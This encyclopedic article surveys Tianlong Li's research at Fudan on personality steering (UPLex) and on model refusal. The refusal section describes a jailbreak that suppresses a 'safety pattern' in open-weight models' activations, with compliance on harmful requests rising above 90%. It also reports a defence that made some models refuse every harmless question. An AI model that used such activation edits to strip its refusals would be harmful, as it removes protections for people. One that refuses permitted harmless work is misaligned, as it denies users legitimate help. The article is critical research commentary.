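# Tianlong Li: research at Fudan University on refusal and personality control in language models

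## Tianlong Li's career and publications

Tianlong Li is a computer scientist who has published since 2023 on neural networks and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His papers list his affiliation as the School of Computer Science at Fudan University in Shanghai. Much of his work is on changing how a language model behaves by intervening in its calculations.

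Li is best identified by two papers on which he is first author. *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) links a model's refusal of harmful requests to particular patterns in its internal activity, and reports that weakening those patterns largely eliminates refusal. The other paper presents UPLex (2025), a method of adjusting the personality a model expresses by changing the probabilities of its next words. In this field, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last authors are usually senior researchers. All of Li's papers have several authors, so the opinions on AI safety in them are shared.

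### Fudan University and regular co-authors

Xiaoqing Zheng and Xuanjing Huang are the senior authors in Li's record. According to his Fudan University staff page, Zheng is an associate professor who supervises doctoral students. He earned his doctorate at Zhejiang University and was a faculty fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His current interests are natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers), machine learning and "biologically plausible learning", the study of training methods closer to what brains could do. The page also uses a new Chinese name for the school, roughly the School of Computational Intelligence and Innovation.

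Huang is a professor and heads the Fudan NLP Lab, the university's natural language processing group. She received her doctorate from Fudan in 1998. She has published more than 200 papers and is on the executive committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main academic society.

Li's papers do not state his degree, his years of study or his supervisor. Zheng is the corresponding author of the refusal paper, which suggests that he is the most likely supervisor.

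Wenhao Liu, Muling Wu, Changze Lv, Xiaohua Wang, Shihan Dou and Zhenghua Wang also recur among Li's co-authors. The first versions of Li's two best-known papers listed only Li, Zheng and Huang, but the published versions both list the same nine people. Someone other than Li led most of the group's other work. Lv led the research on brain-like networks, Wu led the research on more efficient ways of adapting models, and Liu led two studies of model behaviour.

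Li's name is common, so bibliographies can mix his papers with other people's. By April 2024, the *Tianlong Li* page on dblp, a large computer-science database, listed his papers alongside others on a cable-stayed bridge, wheeled robots and internet protocols. dblp's *Xiaoqing Zheng* page also mixes the Fudan researcher's work with papers by authors who write about turbofan engines and solar panels, and it carries a notice that it is not one person's bibliography. Co-authors are a safer way to identify Li's papers than his name alone. Zheng's publication list at Fudan University includes three papers with Li from 2023 and 2024.

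A Tianlong Li is the second author of *OxyGent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), but it is unconfirmed whether this is the Fudan researcher. The paper describes an open-source framework for building systems out of many AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. One such system uses more than 2,000 agents to sort customer-service requests, with 85.6% accuracy compared with 61.3% for a single agent. The Li on this paper, credited with an equal contribution, is at the online retailer JD.com in Beijing. The ACL Anthology, the society's archive of papers, lists *OxyGent* with the Fudan papers on its author page *Tianlong Li*. However, the archive's guide, *Verified authors* (2026), explains that a paper without an ORCID iD (a researcher's personal identifier) can be listed on an author's page merely because the name matches.

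### Tokens, representations and refusal

A language model handles text as **tokens**, each a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's **representation** at that layer. Researchers also call these representations activations or hidden states. The smallest version of Llama 2, a Meta model that Li has used in experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each representation. A single number seldom has an obvious meaning, so it is more informative to compare representations. If a model processes many pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest statements,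 its representations may differ in a regular way.

**Representation engineering** builds on such regularities to study or change a model's behaviour through its representations rather than its prompt, the text that a user supplies. Andy Zou and colleagues set out the approach in *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* (2023), and Li and colleagues say that paper inspired their work on refusal. They also credit Turner and colleagues, who proposed in the same year to control a model by modifying its activations as it runs. By February 2025 the field had its own survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

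**Steering** means changing a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. An engineer can steer a model by adding numbers to its representations. UPLex instead changes the next-token probabilities. **Fine-tuning** is older than steering and takes more computation. It continues training an existing model on chosen data, which permanently changes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training.

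Developers use fine-tuning and other methods to make a model refuse requests such as one for bomb-making instructions. A **jailbreak** is any means of getting the model to answer such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks are prompts that disguise what the user wants. Others tamper with the model's internal workings, which requires access to them. An **open-weight model** gives everyone that access because its developer publishes the parameters for download. Li and his co-authors need such models for their experiments, but they warn that this access also allows misuse, since someone who has located the source of refusal in a downloaded model can also suppress it.

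An intervention can succeed at its immediate aim and still wreck the model's writing. A rough check for this is **perplexity**, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability that the scoring model gave to each token in view of the ones before it, the definition is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

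Li and colleagues use GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of the text their altered models write. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely ones. A sharp rise would suggest that the alteration had garbled the text. A stable score is weaker evidence that the text is still sound, since a fluent answer can be false or irrelevant, and very repetitive text tends to score well.

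### Publications since 2023

Li's first papers at Fudan were about spiking neural networks and had little to do with safety. These networks compute with discrete pulses, whereas ordinary networks pass on decimal numbers. Each neuron adds up its inputs over time, loses part of the total at each step, and emits a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold, so its output at any moment is either 1 or 0. Chips designed for these pulses could use much less energy, but the all-or-nothing output makes the networks hard to train because standard training relies on small, smooth adjustments.

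Lv, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SpikeBERT*, applied this design to language by training a spiking network to imitate BERT, a widely used Google model for analysing text. The network first learned to match BERT's internal features on a large body of unlabelled text, and then to match the predictions of a BERT fine-tuned for a particular classification task. They chose this method after failing to train the network directly, the way BERT was trained. They report accuracy comparable to BERT's on classification tasks in English and Chinese, using about 27.82% of the energy. The energy figure is a theoretical calculation for a specialised chip, so it is little evidence of savings on ordinary hardware. Li was second author and contributed equally with Lv.

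SpikeCLIP followed in October 2023 and extended the idea to images. It trains a spiking network to place images and their written descriptions in a common space, as OpenAI's CLIP does, and then fine-tunes the network for image classification. The authors report results comparable to those of ordinary networks and some ability to recognise objects outside the predefined categories. Li was first author of the preprint and second author, after Lv, of the 2025 journal version.

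In the same month, Li, Zheng and Huang changed subject and posted the first version of the personality paper, whose method intervenes at the end of a model's calculation, where it produces word probabilities. Within three months the group was intervening earlier in the calculation. A December 2023 preprint with Liu as first author introduced RAHF, which aligns models with human preferences by transforming their representations, and in January 2024 Li, Zheng and Huang posted the first version of the refusal paper under the title *Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs*. RED, a less resource-intensive alternative to conventional fine-tuning that edits representations, followed in February. In September a study led by Liu applied representation editing to role-playing agents so that they would decline questions that conflict with what their character knows.

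Li also had a smaller part in work on other problems. One paper describes a prompt-tuning method that adapts a model by training a small set of artificial prompt tokens, with 0.035% as many parameters as the model. Another describes a way to protect both the data and the model in federated learning, where many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Later papers deal with mathematical reasoning and with long contexts, where models tend to overlook information in the middle of a text. The long-context method improved accuracy by up to 11.2% on one retrieval test. A 2024 preprint with 19 authors returned to the theme of the spiking papers, comparing biologically plausible ways of training networks.

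The table combines dates from dblp and the ACL Anthology. ACL, EMNLP and COLING are computational linguistics conferences, and "Findings" are companion volumes for papers accepted outside the main programme. The gap between the first two date columns matters most for UPLex, which took two years to be published in a field where new models appear every few months.

| Work | First version | Formal publication | Li's place among the authors |
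|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeBERT | August 2023 | CogSci 2025; *Neural Networks* 2026 | Second |
| SpikeCLIP | October 2023 | *Neural Networks* 2025 | First, then second |
| Personality control (UPLex) | October 2023 | Findings of EMNLP 2025 | First |
| Prompt tuning | 2023 | Findings of EMNLP 2023 | Sixth |
| Alignment with human preferences (RAHF) | December 2023 | ACL 2024 | Fourth |
| Refusal and jailbreaks | January 2024 | COLING 2025 | First |
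| Representation editing (RED) | February 2024 | ACL 2024 | Fourth |
| Federated learning | June 2024 | Findings of EMNLP 2024 | Sixth |
| Biologically plausible training | June 2024 | Preprint | Fifteenth |
| Refusal in role-playing agents | September 2024 | Findings of ACL 2025 | Fifth |
| Long contexts | March 2025 | Findings of ACL 2026 | Fifth |
| Mathematical reasoning | June 2025 | Preprint | Thirteenth |

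## Personality control through word probabilities, 2023 to 2025

UPLex uses a list of scored words to make each possible next word slightly more or less likely, with the aim of making a language model's answers sound, for instance, more outgoing or less anxious. Unlike most of the group's later work on model behaviour, the method does not change the model's parameters or representations.

The paper went through three main versions. The October 2023 preprint reported tests of the idea on one model, Llama2-13b-chat. Li, Dou and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to six models in the second version, *Tailoring Personality Traits in Large Language Models via Unsupervisedly-Built Personalized Lexicons*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *UPLex* in the Findings of EMNLP. The author list grew from three to nine in the second version, and two of the nine names changed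 before publication.

Li and colleagues believe people would find a chatbot more useful if its manner suited them. They argue that fine-tuning is expensive and that prompts cannot adjust a trait in small steps. Their method, UPLex, is meant to work like a set of sliders, one for each trait.

### The Big Five and situational questions

The traits come from the Big Five, the model of personality that psychologists use most. It describes people by their openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (anxiety and unstable moods). The usual test is a questionnaire on which people rate how well short statements describe them.

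Li and colleagues considered direct personality questions too abstract for chatbots, whose training affects how they answer questions about themselves. They instead used situational judgment tests, which employers use to select staff. These tests describe a situation and ask what the person would do. For example, one question asks whether the model would go along with a partner's idea of starting a YouTube channel about its hobbies, whereas a direct questionnaire might ask whether it is an unconventional risk-taker. The researchers also prompted the model to play a human and answer directly.

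GPT-4 drafted 400 questions for each trait, and the authors removed duplicates and weak questions by hand, leaving 200 per trait and 1,000 in all.

### Building and applying the word list

The word list comes from a second set of texts. The authors had GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models answer every question twice, once as someone with an extremely high level of the trait and once as someone with an extremely low level. A program then split the answers into tokens, adding one to a token's count for that trait each time it appeared in a "high" answer and subtracting one each time it appeared in a "low" answer. They call this process unsupervised because nobody labels individual words, although the instructions given to the models label each answer as high or low.

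Raw counts vary enormously, so the next step compresses them. If *v* is a token's count for a trait, its score is

$$L = S \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{v}{N}\right)$$

where *S* sets the largest possible score and tanh is a curve that flattens out towards 1 and −1. A search picks *N* so that the average positive and negative scores are close to a chosen size. On two of the models a target of about 0.3 lowered extraversion most, while much larger or smaller targets left the model closer to its usual behaviour.

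The list comes into play each time the model is about to produce a token. The software first discards unlikely candidates, keeping those that together make up 95% of the probability. It then multiplies each remaining probability *p* by 1 + *G*, where

$$G = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{5} \beta_t L_t$$

Here *L<sub>t</sub>* is the token's score for trait *t*. The user sets *β<sub>t</sub>* above zero to strengthen that trait or below zero to weaken it, and *α* scales the whole effect. The software then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token at random according to the new probabilities.

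In an invented example, a model has begun the sentence "At parties I like to", and its candidates for the next word are "listen" at 0.5, "dance" at 0.3 and "eat" at 0.2. Their extraversion scores are −0.3, +0.3 and 0. With *α* and the *β* for extraversion both at 1, and the other traits at 0, the products are 0.35, 0.39 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 0.94, gives about 0.37, 0.41 and 0.21, so "dance" becomes more likely than "listen". With *β* at −1, the probability of "listen" would rise to about 0.61. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a small change in probabilities near the beginning can change the whole answer.

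Because the filter comes first, UPLex can never select a token that the filter has removed, which should limit the damage to fluency. The formula needs *G* to stay above −1, since a lower value would produce a negative probability, so users cannot turn the sliders up indefinitely. They also need access to the model's full set of probabilities and a separate list for each way of splitting text into tokens.

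A fixed list ignores context, so "outgoing" gets the same adjustment after "I am" as after "I am not". Counts can also reflect length rather than personality, because if the "high" answers are longer, even neutral words will tend to receive positive scores. This is a realistic worry, since the dialogues GPT-3.5 wrote for each trait in *P-Tailor* (Dan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averaged about 40 words per turn for high extraversion and 12 for low.

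### Results on six models

In the second version, the researchers tested models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, all from 2023. For each setting, they adjusted one trait at a time, scored that trait from 1 to 5, and averaged the five results. Llama2-13b-chat assigned the scores by reading each question and answer and choosing one of five levels, from very low to very high.

| Model | Mean score at *β* = −1 | Unmodified | Mean score at *β* = 1 | Total shift | Correlation with *β* |
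|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 4.29 | 4.43 | 4.56 | 0.27 | 0.991 |
| OpenChat3.5-7b | 3.63 | 3.98 | 4.24 | 0.61 | 0.986 |
| Neural-chat-7b | 3.81 | 4.00 | 4.22 | 0.41 | 0.989 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 3.58 | 4.04 | 4.34 | 0.75 | 0.983 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 3.86 | 4.14 | 4.32 | 0.47 | 0.964 |
| Yi-34b-Chat | 4.14 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 0.28 | 0.941 |

The final version reports a correlation of 0.982 for Yi-34b-Chat, which puts all six correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The scores move in the intended direction on every model, which is reasonable evidence that the word list has some effect. The authors make the stronger claim that the correlations prove fine-grained control.

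The correlations are weaker evidence for that than they look. Each is calculated from five averaged points, at *β* values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and almost any steady rise across five points gives a correlation above 0.9. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Llama2-7b-chat has the highest correlation but the smallest shift, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is roughly the size of the standard deviation reported for each of its means.

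Averaging over five traits hides further differences in how well the method controls each one. In the October 2023 version, increasing *β* from −1.5 to 1.5 raised Llama2-13b-chat's extraversion score from 2.82 to 3.74 but its conscientiousness score only from 4.18 to 4.30. At *β* = 1, the conscientiousness score was slightly lower than with no intervention.

Li and coauthors also changed several traits of Llama2-13b-chat at once. They ran four tests with two traits, two with three and two with four, and the scores changed in the expected direction. Every test raised neuroticism and lowered one or more of the other traits. They chose these combinations to match an analysis of 144,117 people, in which neuroticism tended to go with lower scores on the other four traits. They reasoned that if they raised openness and lowered extraversion, which usually rise and fall together, they could not tell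 what had caused the result. The choice is understandable, but it leaves untested the harder cases, in which traits must move against their usual pattern. Li and coauthors still conclude that UPLex can produce "any desired combination" of the traits.

### Problems with the evaluation

The test reuses the questions from which the word list was built. An answer about a party will tend to contain party words, and the list already contains scores for those words from other answers to that question. The results therefore show how UPLex performs on familiar situations. A fairer test would build the list from some of the questions and score the model on the rest.

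The experiment uses Llama2-13b-chat in too many roles. It helped write the answers used to build the word list, is one of the six models tested, and grades all six. If it associates certain words with extraversion, it may put them into the "high" answers and later give credit for them when grading.

To check the grading, the authors asked ten volunteers to rate answers from three of the models, 40 for each trait. The volunteers' scores were close to the judge's. But they rated only unmodified models, so their ratings support the judge's baseline scores without showing whether a person would notice the changes UPLex makes.

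One of the paper's examples gives reason for doubt. A model is asked how it gets its car serviced on time. Without UPLex, it writes a nine-step plan, which counts as high conscientiousness. With UPLex set to reduce the trait, it writes a shorter answer about booking the service, putting it in a calendar and setting a reminder a few days ahead. The paper labels this low conscientiousness, but most readers would probably see a more concise answer from an equally organised person.

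Li and colleagues compare UPLex with fine-tuning and prompting on cost and convenience, but the second version of their paper includes no experiment comparing it with either. No independent group appears to have tested UPLex. Dan and colleagues cite the 2023 preprint as one of the few studies to base a model's personality on psychological theory, but they leave its method out of their comparison.

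### Other ways of controlling personality

Experiments on other methods give some idea of how UPLex might have fared. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024), Deng, Tang and colleagues looked for individual units, or neurons, that are active more often when a model plays one end of a trait than when it plays the other. They found about 20,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then boosted those linked to the end they wanted and switched off those linked to its opposite.

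They compared neuron editing with several alternatives, adding the scores for the high and low ends of each trait for a maximum of 10. Neuron editing and a detailed written description of the personality both averaged 9.43, fine-tuning averaged 9.61, and a one-adjective prompt averaged 8.39. Five human judges then ranked the altered models' answers to 200 questions and put neuron editing (average rank 2.27) just ahead of the detailed prompt (2.32). Neuron editing also had steadier scores.

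A well-written prompt is therefore a strong alternative to UPLex, which would need to outperform it to justify the added complexity. Deng and colleagues mainly tested the extremes of each trait, so their comparison does not show whether prompts can produce intermediate levels, where Li and colleagues see UPLex's advantage.

Prompting may also have been a weaker option for the models Li's group used. Dan and colleagues found that asking Llama-2-7b-chat for high or low levels of a trait made practically no difference, with an average gap of −0.07 points between the two, compared with 3.12 for GPT-4. Their own method, which trains small add-on modules and lets each specialise in particular traits, produced a gap of 3.72 on Llama-2-7b-chat. Adding vectors to the same model's representations produced a gap of 0.62, which they considered small. UPLex moved that model by 0.27. The questions, judges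 and settings all differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that UPLex has a mild effect.

Much of the later research works on representations, and Anthropic's persona vectors are the best-known example. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the technique starts from a plain-language description of a trait, collects the model's activations with and without that trait, and takes the difference between the two averages. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model for unwanted changes in character, which UPLex does not allow. In a follow-up described in the same book, researchers built ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait, and combined them arithmetically.

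*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that Big Five vectors were useful for detecting traits, but how well they changed those traits depended heavily on context. Explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the vectors. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that a trait first grew and then faded as the intervention became stronger. Deng and colleagues found that stronger editing made the personality clearer but the writing less fluent.

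By the time UPLex appeared in print, other methods also offered its main advantage. *Personality Vector* (2025), presented at the same conference, reports continuous control over the strength of a trait. The method subtracts a model's original parameters from those of a version fine-tuned for the trait, then adds the difference to other models. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, needed only 12 examples to edit a model's personality and checked the results with human raters. UPLex remains one of the simplest methods to understand because anyone can read the list and see which words it favours.

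### Whether the scores measure personality

All these methods depend on measuring a model's personality, and researchers disagree about whether the available tests do that. *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey by Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes experiments in which models' questionnaire scores varied with the order of the answer options or with small changes in the prompt. Li's results show similar instability. Unmodified Llama2-13b-chat averaged 3.77 in the first version of the paper and 4.14 in the second, a bigger difference than UPLex produced in some other models.

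TRAIT fares better in the survey. It has 8,000 multiple-choice questions set in concrete situations, and it proved less sensitive to wording and order. This lends some support to Li and colleagues' decision to use situations rather than direct questions.

A second problem is that models may not act as they describe themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave 12 open models a Big Five questionnaire, with 27 answers to each item under varied conditions, and reports a gap between their self-descriptions and their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that the two can agree under some conditions, and examines how much of the gap comes from the questionnaires. Answers to situational questions are more detailed than questionnaire ratings, but a model that writes "I would plan the party" is still only describing what it would do.

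High scores could also reflect style more than character, especially when a method works by promoting certain words. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued training Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as legal or biomedical writing, and the model's questionnaire scores shifted. They linked higher extraversion to how often the training text used imperatives.

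The most direct evidence on model judges comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), in which 151 people and a panel of language models rated 2,500 samples of model behaviour. The two groups' ratings correlated moderately (0.51), but the models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09). On responsiveness, one of the paper's five factors, self-descriptions correlated much more strongly with the model judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). Language models may therefore share ideas about personality that people do not, and the evidence that UPLex changes personality comes from a single model judge.

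## From a jailbreak method to an account of refusal, 2024 to 2025

The refusal paper began in January 2024 as *Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs*, a short paper on jailbreaking models by altering their internal representations. The February version added a defence. By August the paper had eight authors and a new title, *Rethinking Jailbreaking through the Lens of Representation Engineering*, and Li, Dou and colleagues (2024) now presented it as a study of why models refuse harmful requests. It appeared at COLING in January 2025 under its final title, *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*.

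The method is more interesting as evidence about how refusal works than as a jailbreak. It needs full access to a model's internals, so it does not directly threaten chatbots that people use through a website. Li and colleagues concede that it has little practical use for jailbreaking.

### The safety pattern

In the paper, Li and colleagues hypothesize that harmful requests on very different topics all trigger a shared pattern of activity in a model's representations, and that refusal depends on this pattern, which they call the **safety pattern**. They describe it as the "fundamental cause" of refusal in the August version, but suggest more cautiously in the published abstract that a model's ability to protect itself is linked to such patterns.

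To find the pattern, the researchers built JailEval, a dataset of 90 pairs of questions, with ten pairs on each of nine topics. The two questions in a pair have almost the same wording and differ in little except that one is harmful. In one pair, for example, one question is about poisoning a dog and the other is about pampering it.

The authors compare a model to a housing estate. A jewel thief alerts the jeweller and a drug thief alerts the pharmacist, but any thief alerts the security guard. The safety pattern is like the guard because it responds in much the same way whatever the topic.

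Some of JailEval's "malicious" questions are fairly innocent. One asks how likely the user is to develop type 2 diabetes, and another asks how a government can keep its surveillance work from leaking. The dataset therefore covers several kinds of requests that chatbots tend to decline, including requests for professional advice as well as those that could hurt someone.

### What suppressing the pattern did

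The researchers tested eight open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Suppressing the safety pattern raised the share of requests that Llama2-7B-chat answered from 0.39% to 96.92% on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. The other seven models also ended above 90%. The Llama 2 result is more informative than the one for Zephyr-7B-beta, which answered nearly half of the requests even before it was altered.

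GPT-4 judged the responses, and five volunteers checked them. Their instructions were to judge whether the model had answered or refused, and the volunteers marked repetitive or incoherent text as a failure. The percentages therefore measure the loss of refusal and provide little information about whether the answers were accurate or dangerous.

The researchers also had to show that they had removed something specific to refusal rather than simply damaged the model. Their best evidence is that the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 47.04 to 46.89. A control experiment also supports their claim. When they altered randomly chosen parts of Llama2-7B-chat's representations, the text became garbled, with an average perplexity of 231 compared with 4.9 for their method. But because the random changes garbled the text, the experiment does not test whether a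 different change that left the writing intact would also have weakened refusal.

The other evidence on side effects is mixed. Perplexity rose markedly for some models, including Llama2-7B-chat and Yi-34B, and fell for Llama3-8B, although the authors call the change minimal. MMLU can also miss damage that other tests detect. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to suppress refusal in seven models, and all seven scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Gemma 2 9B's score, for instance, fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

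In one example that Li's paper presents as a success, the altered model responds to a question about filming pornography with advice on filming nature documentaries. The model no longer refuses, but it doesn't answer the question either. This is hard to reconcile with the published abstract's claim that the patterns have little effect on the meaning of the text.

To explain why suppression works, Li and colleagues plotted the models' representations with t-SNE, which reduces data with thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep similar points together. In the plots for two Llama 2 models, harmful and harmless questions formed separate clusters, which merged when the researchers suppressed the safety pattern. Jailbreak prompts lay closer to the harmless questions, and strengthening the pattern moved them back towards the harmful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that disguised prompts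 work by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one in the model's representations.

The maps are consistent with this explanation but are weak evidence for it. t-SNE is good at showing which points are neighbours, but the argument relies on distances and directions, which t-SNE doesn't show reliably. The researchers also derived the pattern from the difference between harmful and harmless questions, so adding it will tend to push any prompt towards the harmful side, which partly accounts for the movement towards the harmful cluster.

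The January 2024 version went further and said that fine-tuning does not affect the method, but it tested only two models, too few for a general claim. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) warn in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can substantially reorganise a model's representations, so they do not assume their own findings hold for models trained in other ways.

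### The defence and its missing test

The defence strengthens the safety pattern instead of suppressing it. For the published version, the researchers collected three sets of 50 jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama2-7B-chat. With the pattern strengthened, only 8, 9 and 5 prompts from the three sets still worked, so the defence stopped 128 of the 150, or about 85%. In the August version, the researchers had reported that all the jailbreak prompts became ineffective, which is less believable than the published counts.

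Part of the drop may be due to chance, because the models' outputs are partly random and a prompt that worked once can fail the next time even without a defence. The prompts were also designed to work against an undefended model, and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for prompts that get past it.

A more serious problem is that a model can block every jailbreak by refusing all requests, which makes it useless to ordinary users. In the February version's test with harmless questions, two models with a strengthened safety pattern refused every one. This is an extreme case of **over-refusal**, the refusal of harmless requests.

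The solution proposed in February was a detector that controls when the defence intervenes, so that harmless questions are unaffected. It reached 99.36% accuracy on its test set. Because most real requests are harmless, even this small error rate could produce many false alarms. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. Out of a million requests, it would catch about 994 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 6,400 harmless ones.

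If the detector can reliably recognise harmful requests, the developer could block whatever it flags, and strengthening the safety pattern would add little. Combining the two would be worthwhile only if it worked better than the detector alone.

The published version leaves out the detector and the test with harmless questions, so readers cannot tell whether the defence made Llama2-7B-chat better at resisting jailbreaks or made it refuse nearly everything. The February result makes the second explanation a real possibility.

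The missing result would have supported the paper's theory. If strengthening the pattern makes a model refuse even harmless questions, that is good evidence that the pattern can cause refusal. It is also a strong reason against using the pattern as a defence.

Later experiments suggest that other methods share this problem. Joad and colleagues took three open models and strengthened eleven kinds of refusal, one at a time. They chose test requests so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. On Gemma-2-9B, all eleven interventions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%, so the model refused more often without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

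Wollschläger and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find interventions that made models refuse more harmful requests at any given level of over-refusal. A developer would still have to choose how much over-refusal to accept, and the published version of Li's paper gives no figures to guide that choice.

### The authors' views on open-weight models

Li and his co-authors believe that much jailbreak research relies on ever more ingenious prompts and so misses the essence of the problem, which they locate in the model's internal activity. They say they know of no effective defence once users have full access to a model, and they urge developers of open models to attend to misuse.

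Their defence strengthens the safety pattern. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply it for every user, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out. The August version lists preventing abuse as an unsolved problem.

In the same version, the authors say they plan to put the code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. This is normal practice and lets other researchers check the results, but it is in some tension with the warning about misuse, and the authors do not discuss this.

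### One refusal direction or several

Later researchers mostly discuss refusal in terms of directions, meaning consistent shifts in a model's internal representations. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal, because suppressing it makes a model answer harmful requests and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Li's safety pattern is similar, since it is also one fixed pattern meant to account for refusal on every topic.

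By 2025 this picture looked too simple. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction affects refusal. They also asked whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms. Two directions at right angles can still influence each other as a model processes text, so the researchers required that intervening on one direction leave the other unchanged. Several refusal directions met this stricter standard.

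Joad and colleagues also studied other reasons for declining a request, such as missing information or abilities that the model lacks. The directions for their eleven categories were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Strengthening any of them still increased refusal by about the same amount, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. One direction led to responses emphasizing that the model was not human, and another led to brief statements of confusion.

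The researchers then broke the representations down into simpler features and found an explanation for this. A small core of features was active in all eleven kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few. Suppressing the direction for a single category usually left most other refusals in place, whereas suppressing a direction based on a mixture of all eleven had a much broader effect. JailEval mixes nine topics, so Li's safety pattern may be a similar blend. That would explain why it worked on test sets that other researchers had written. The "guard" in the authors' comparison would also then stand for several directions rather than one.

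*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar division in Gemma-2-9B between refusing harmful requests and declining questions about the model itself. Suppressing the direction for either kind of refusal mainly reduced that kind. A single direction calculated by Arditi's method overlapped more with the direction for harmful requests (0.68) than with the direction for questions about the model (0.24).

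The most direct evidence against a single pattern comes from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that one candidate direction reversed only 4% of the model's refusals and another reversed none. A third removed 88%, but only by making the text incoherent. None of the eight models Li tested reasons this way, so his results may not apply to newer systems. Overall, the evidence supports the weaker form of his hypothesis, that harmful requests produce recognisable activity that contributes to refusal, but the stronger claim that one pattern is the fundamental cause now looks doubtful.

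### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Li's method cannot separate the representation of harm from the refusal because, in the pairs used to find the safety pattern, the harmful question is also the one the model refuses.

In 2025 Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal by also examining harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, the representations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but a few formatting tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

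To check that the difference was real, the researchers gave models a harmless request, then asked whether it could cause harm. They told the models to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though it makes models refuse harmless requests. Reversing the usual replies is clever because "Certainly" normally signals compliance, so a greater tendency to refuse would not explain the change.

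These results complicate Li's explanation of jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. These prompts interrupt the step from recognising harm to refusing, whereas Li and his co-authors suppose that jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless. Other jailbreaks may still work the way Li describes, but his maps cannot distinguish the two kinds.

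The distinction also offers a better basis for the kind of detector that Li's group tried in February 2024. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. On prompts that use persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. It can also identify when a model refuses a request that it represents as harmless, a mistake Li's defence often made. Malicious fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour but left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

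*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that strengthens the connection between the harmfulness and refusal directions. The method aims to make models safer without reducing their general abilities. Unlike Li's defence, it needs no intervention while the model runs.

### Place in later research

Li's paper came early in this line of work but is not the one that later papers usually respond to. Wollschläger and colleagues and Joad and colleagues both present their findings as a challenge to Arditi's single-direction account of refusal, and Joad and colleagues do not cite Li's paper.

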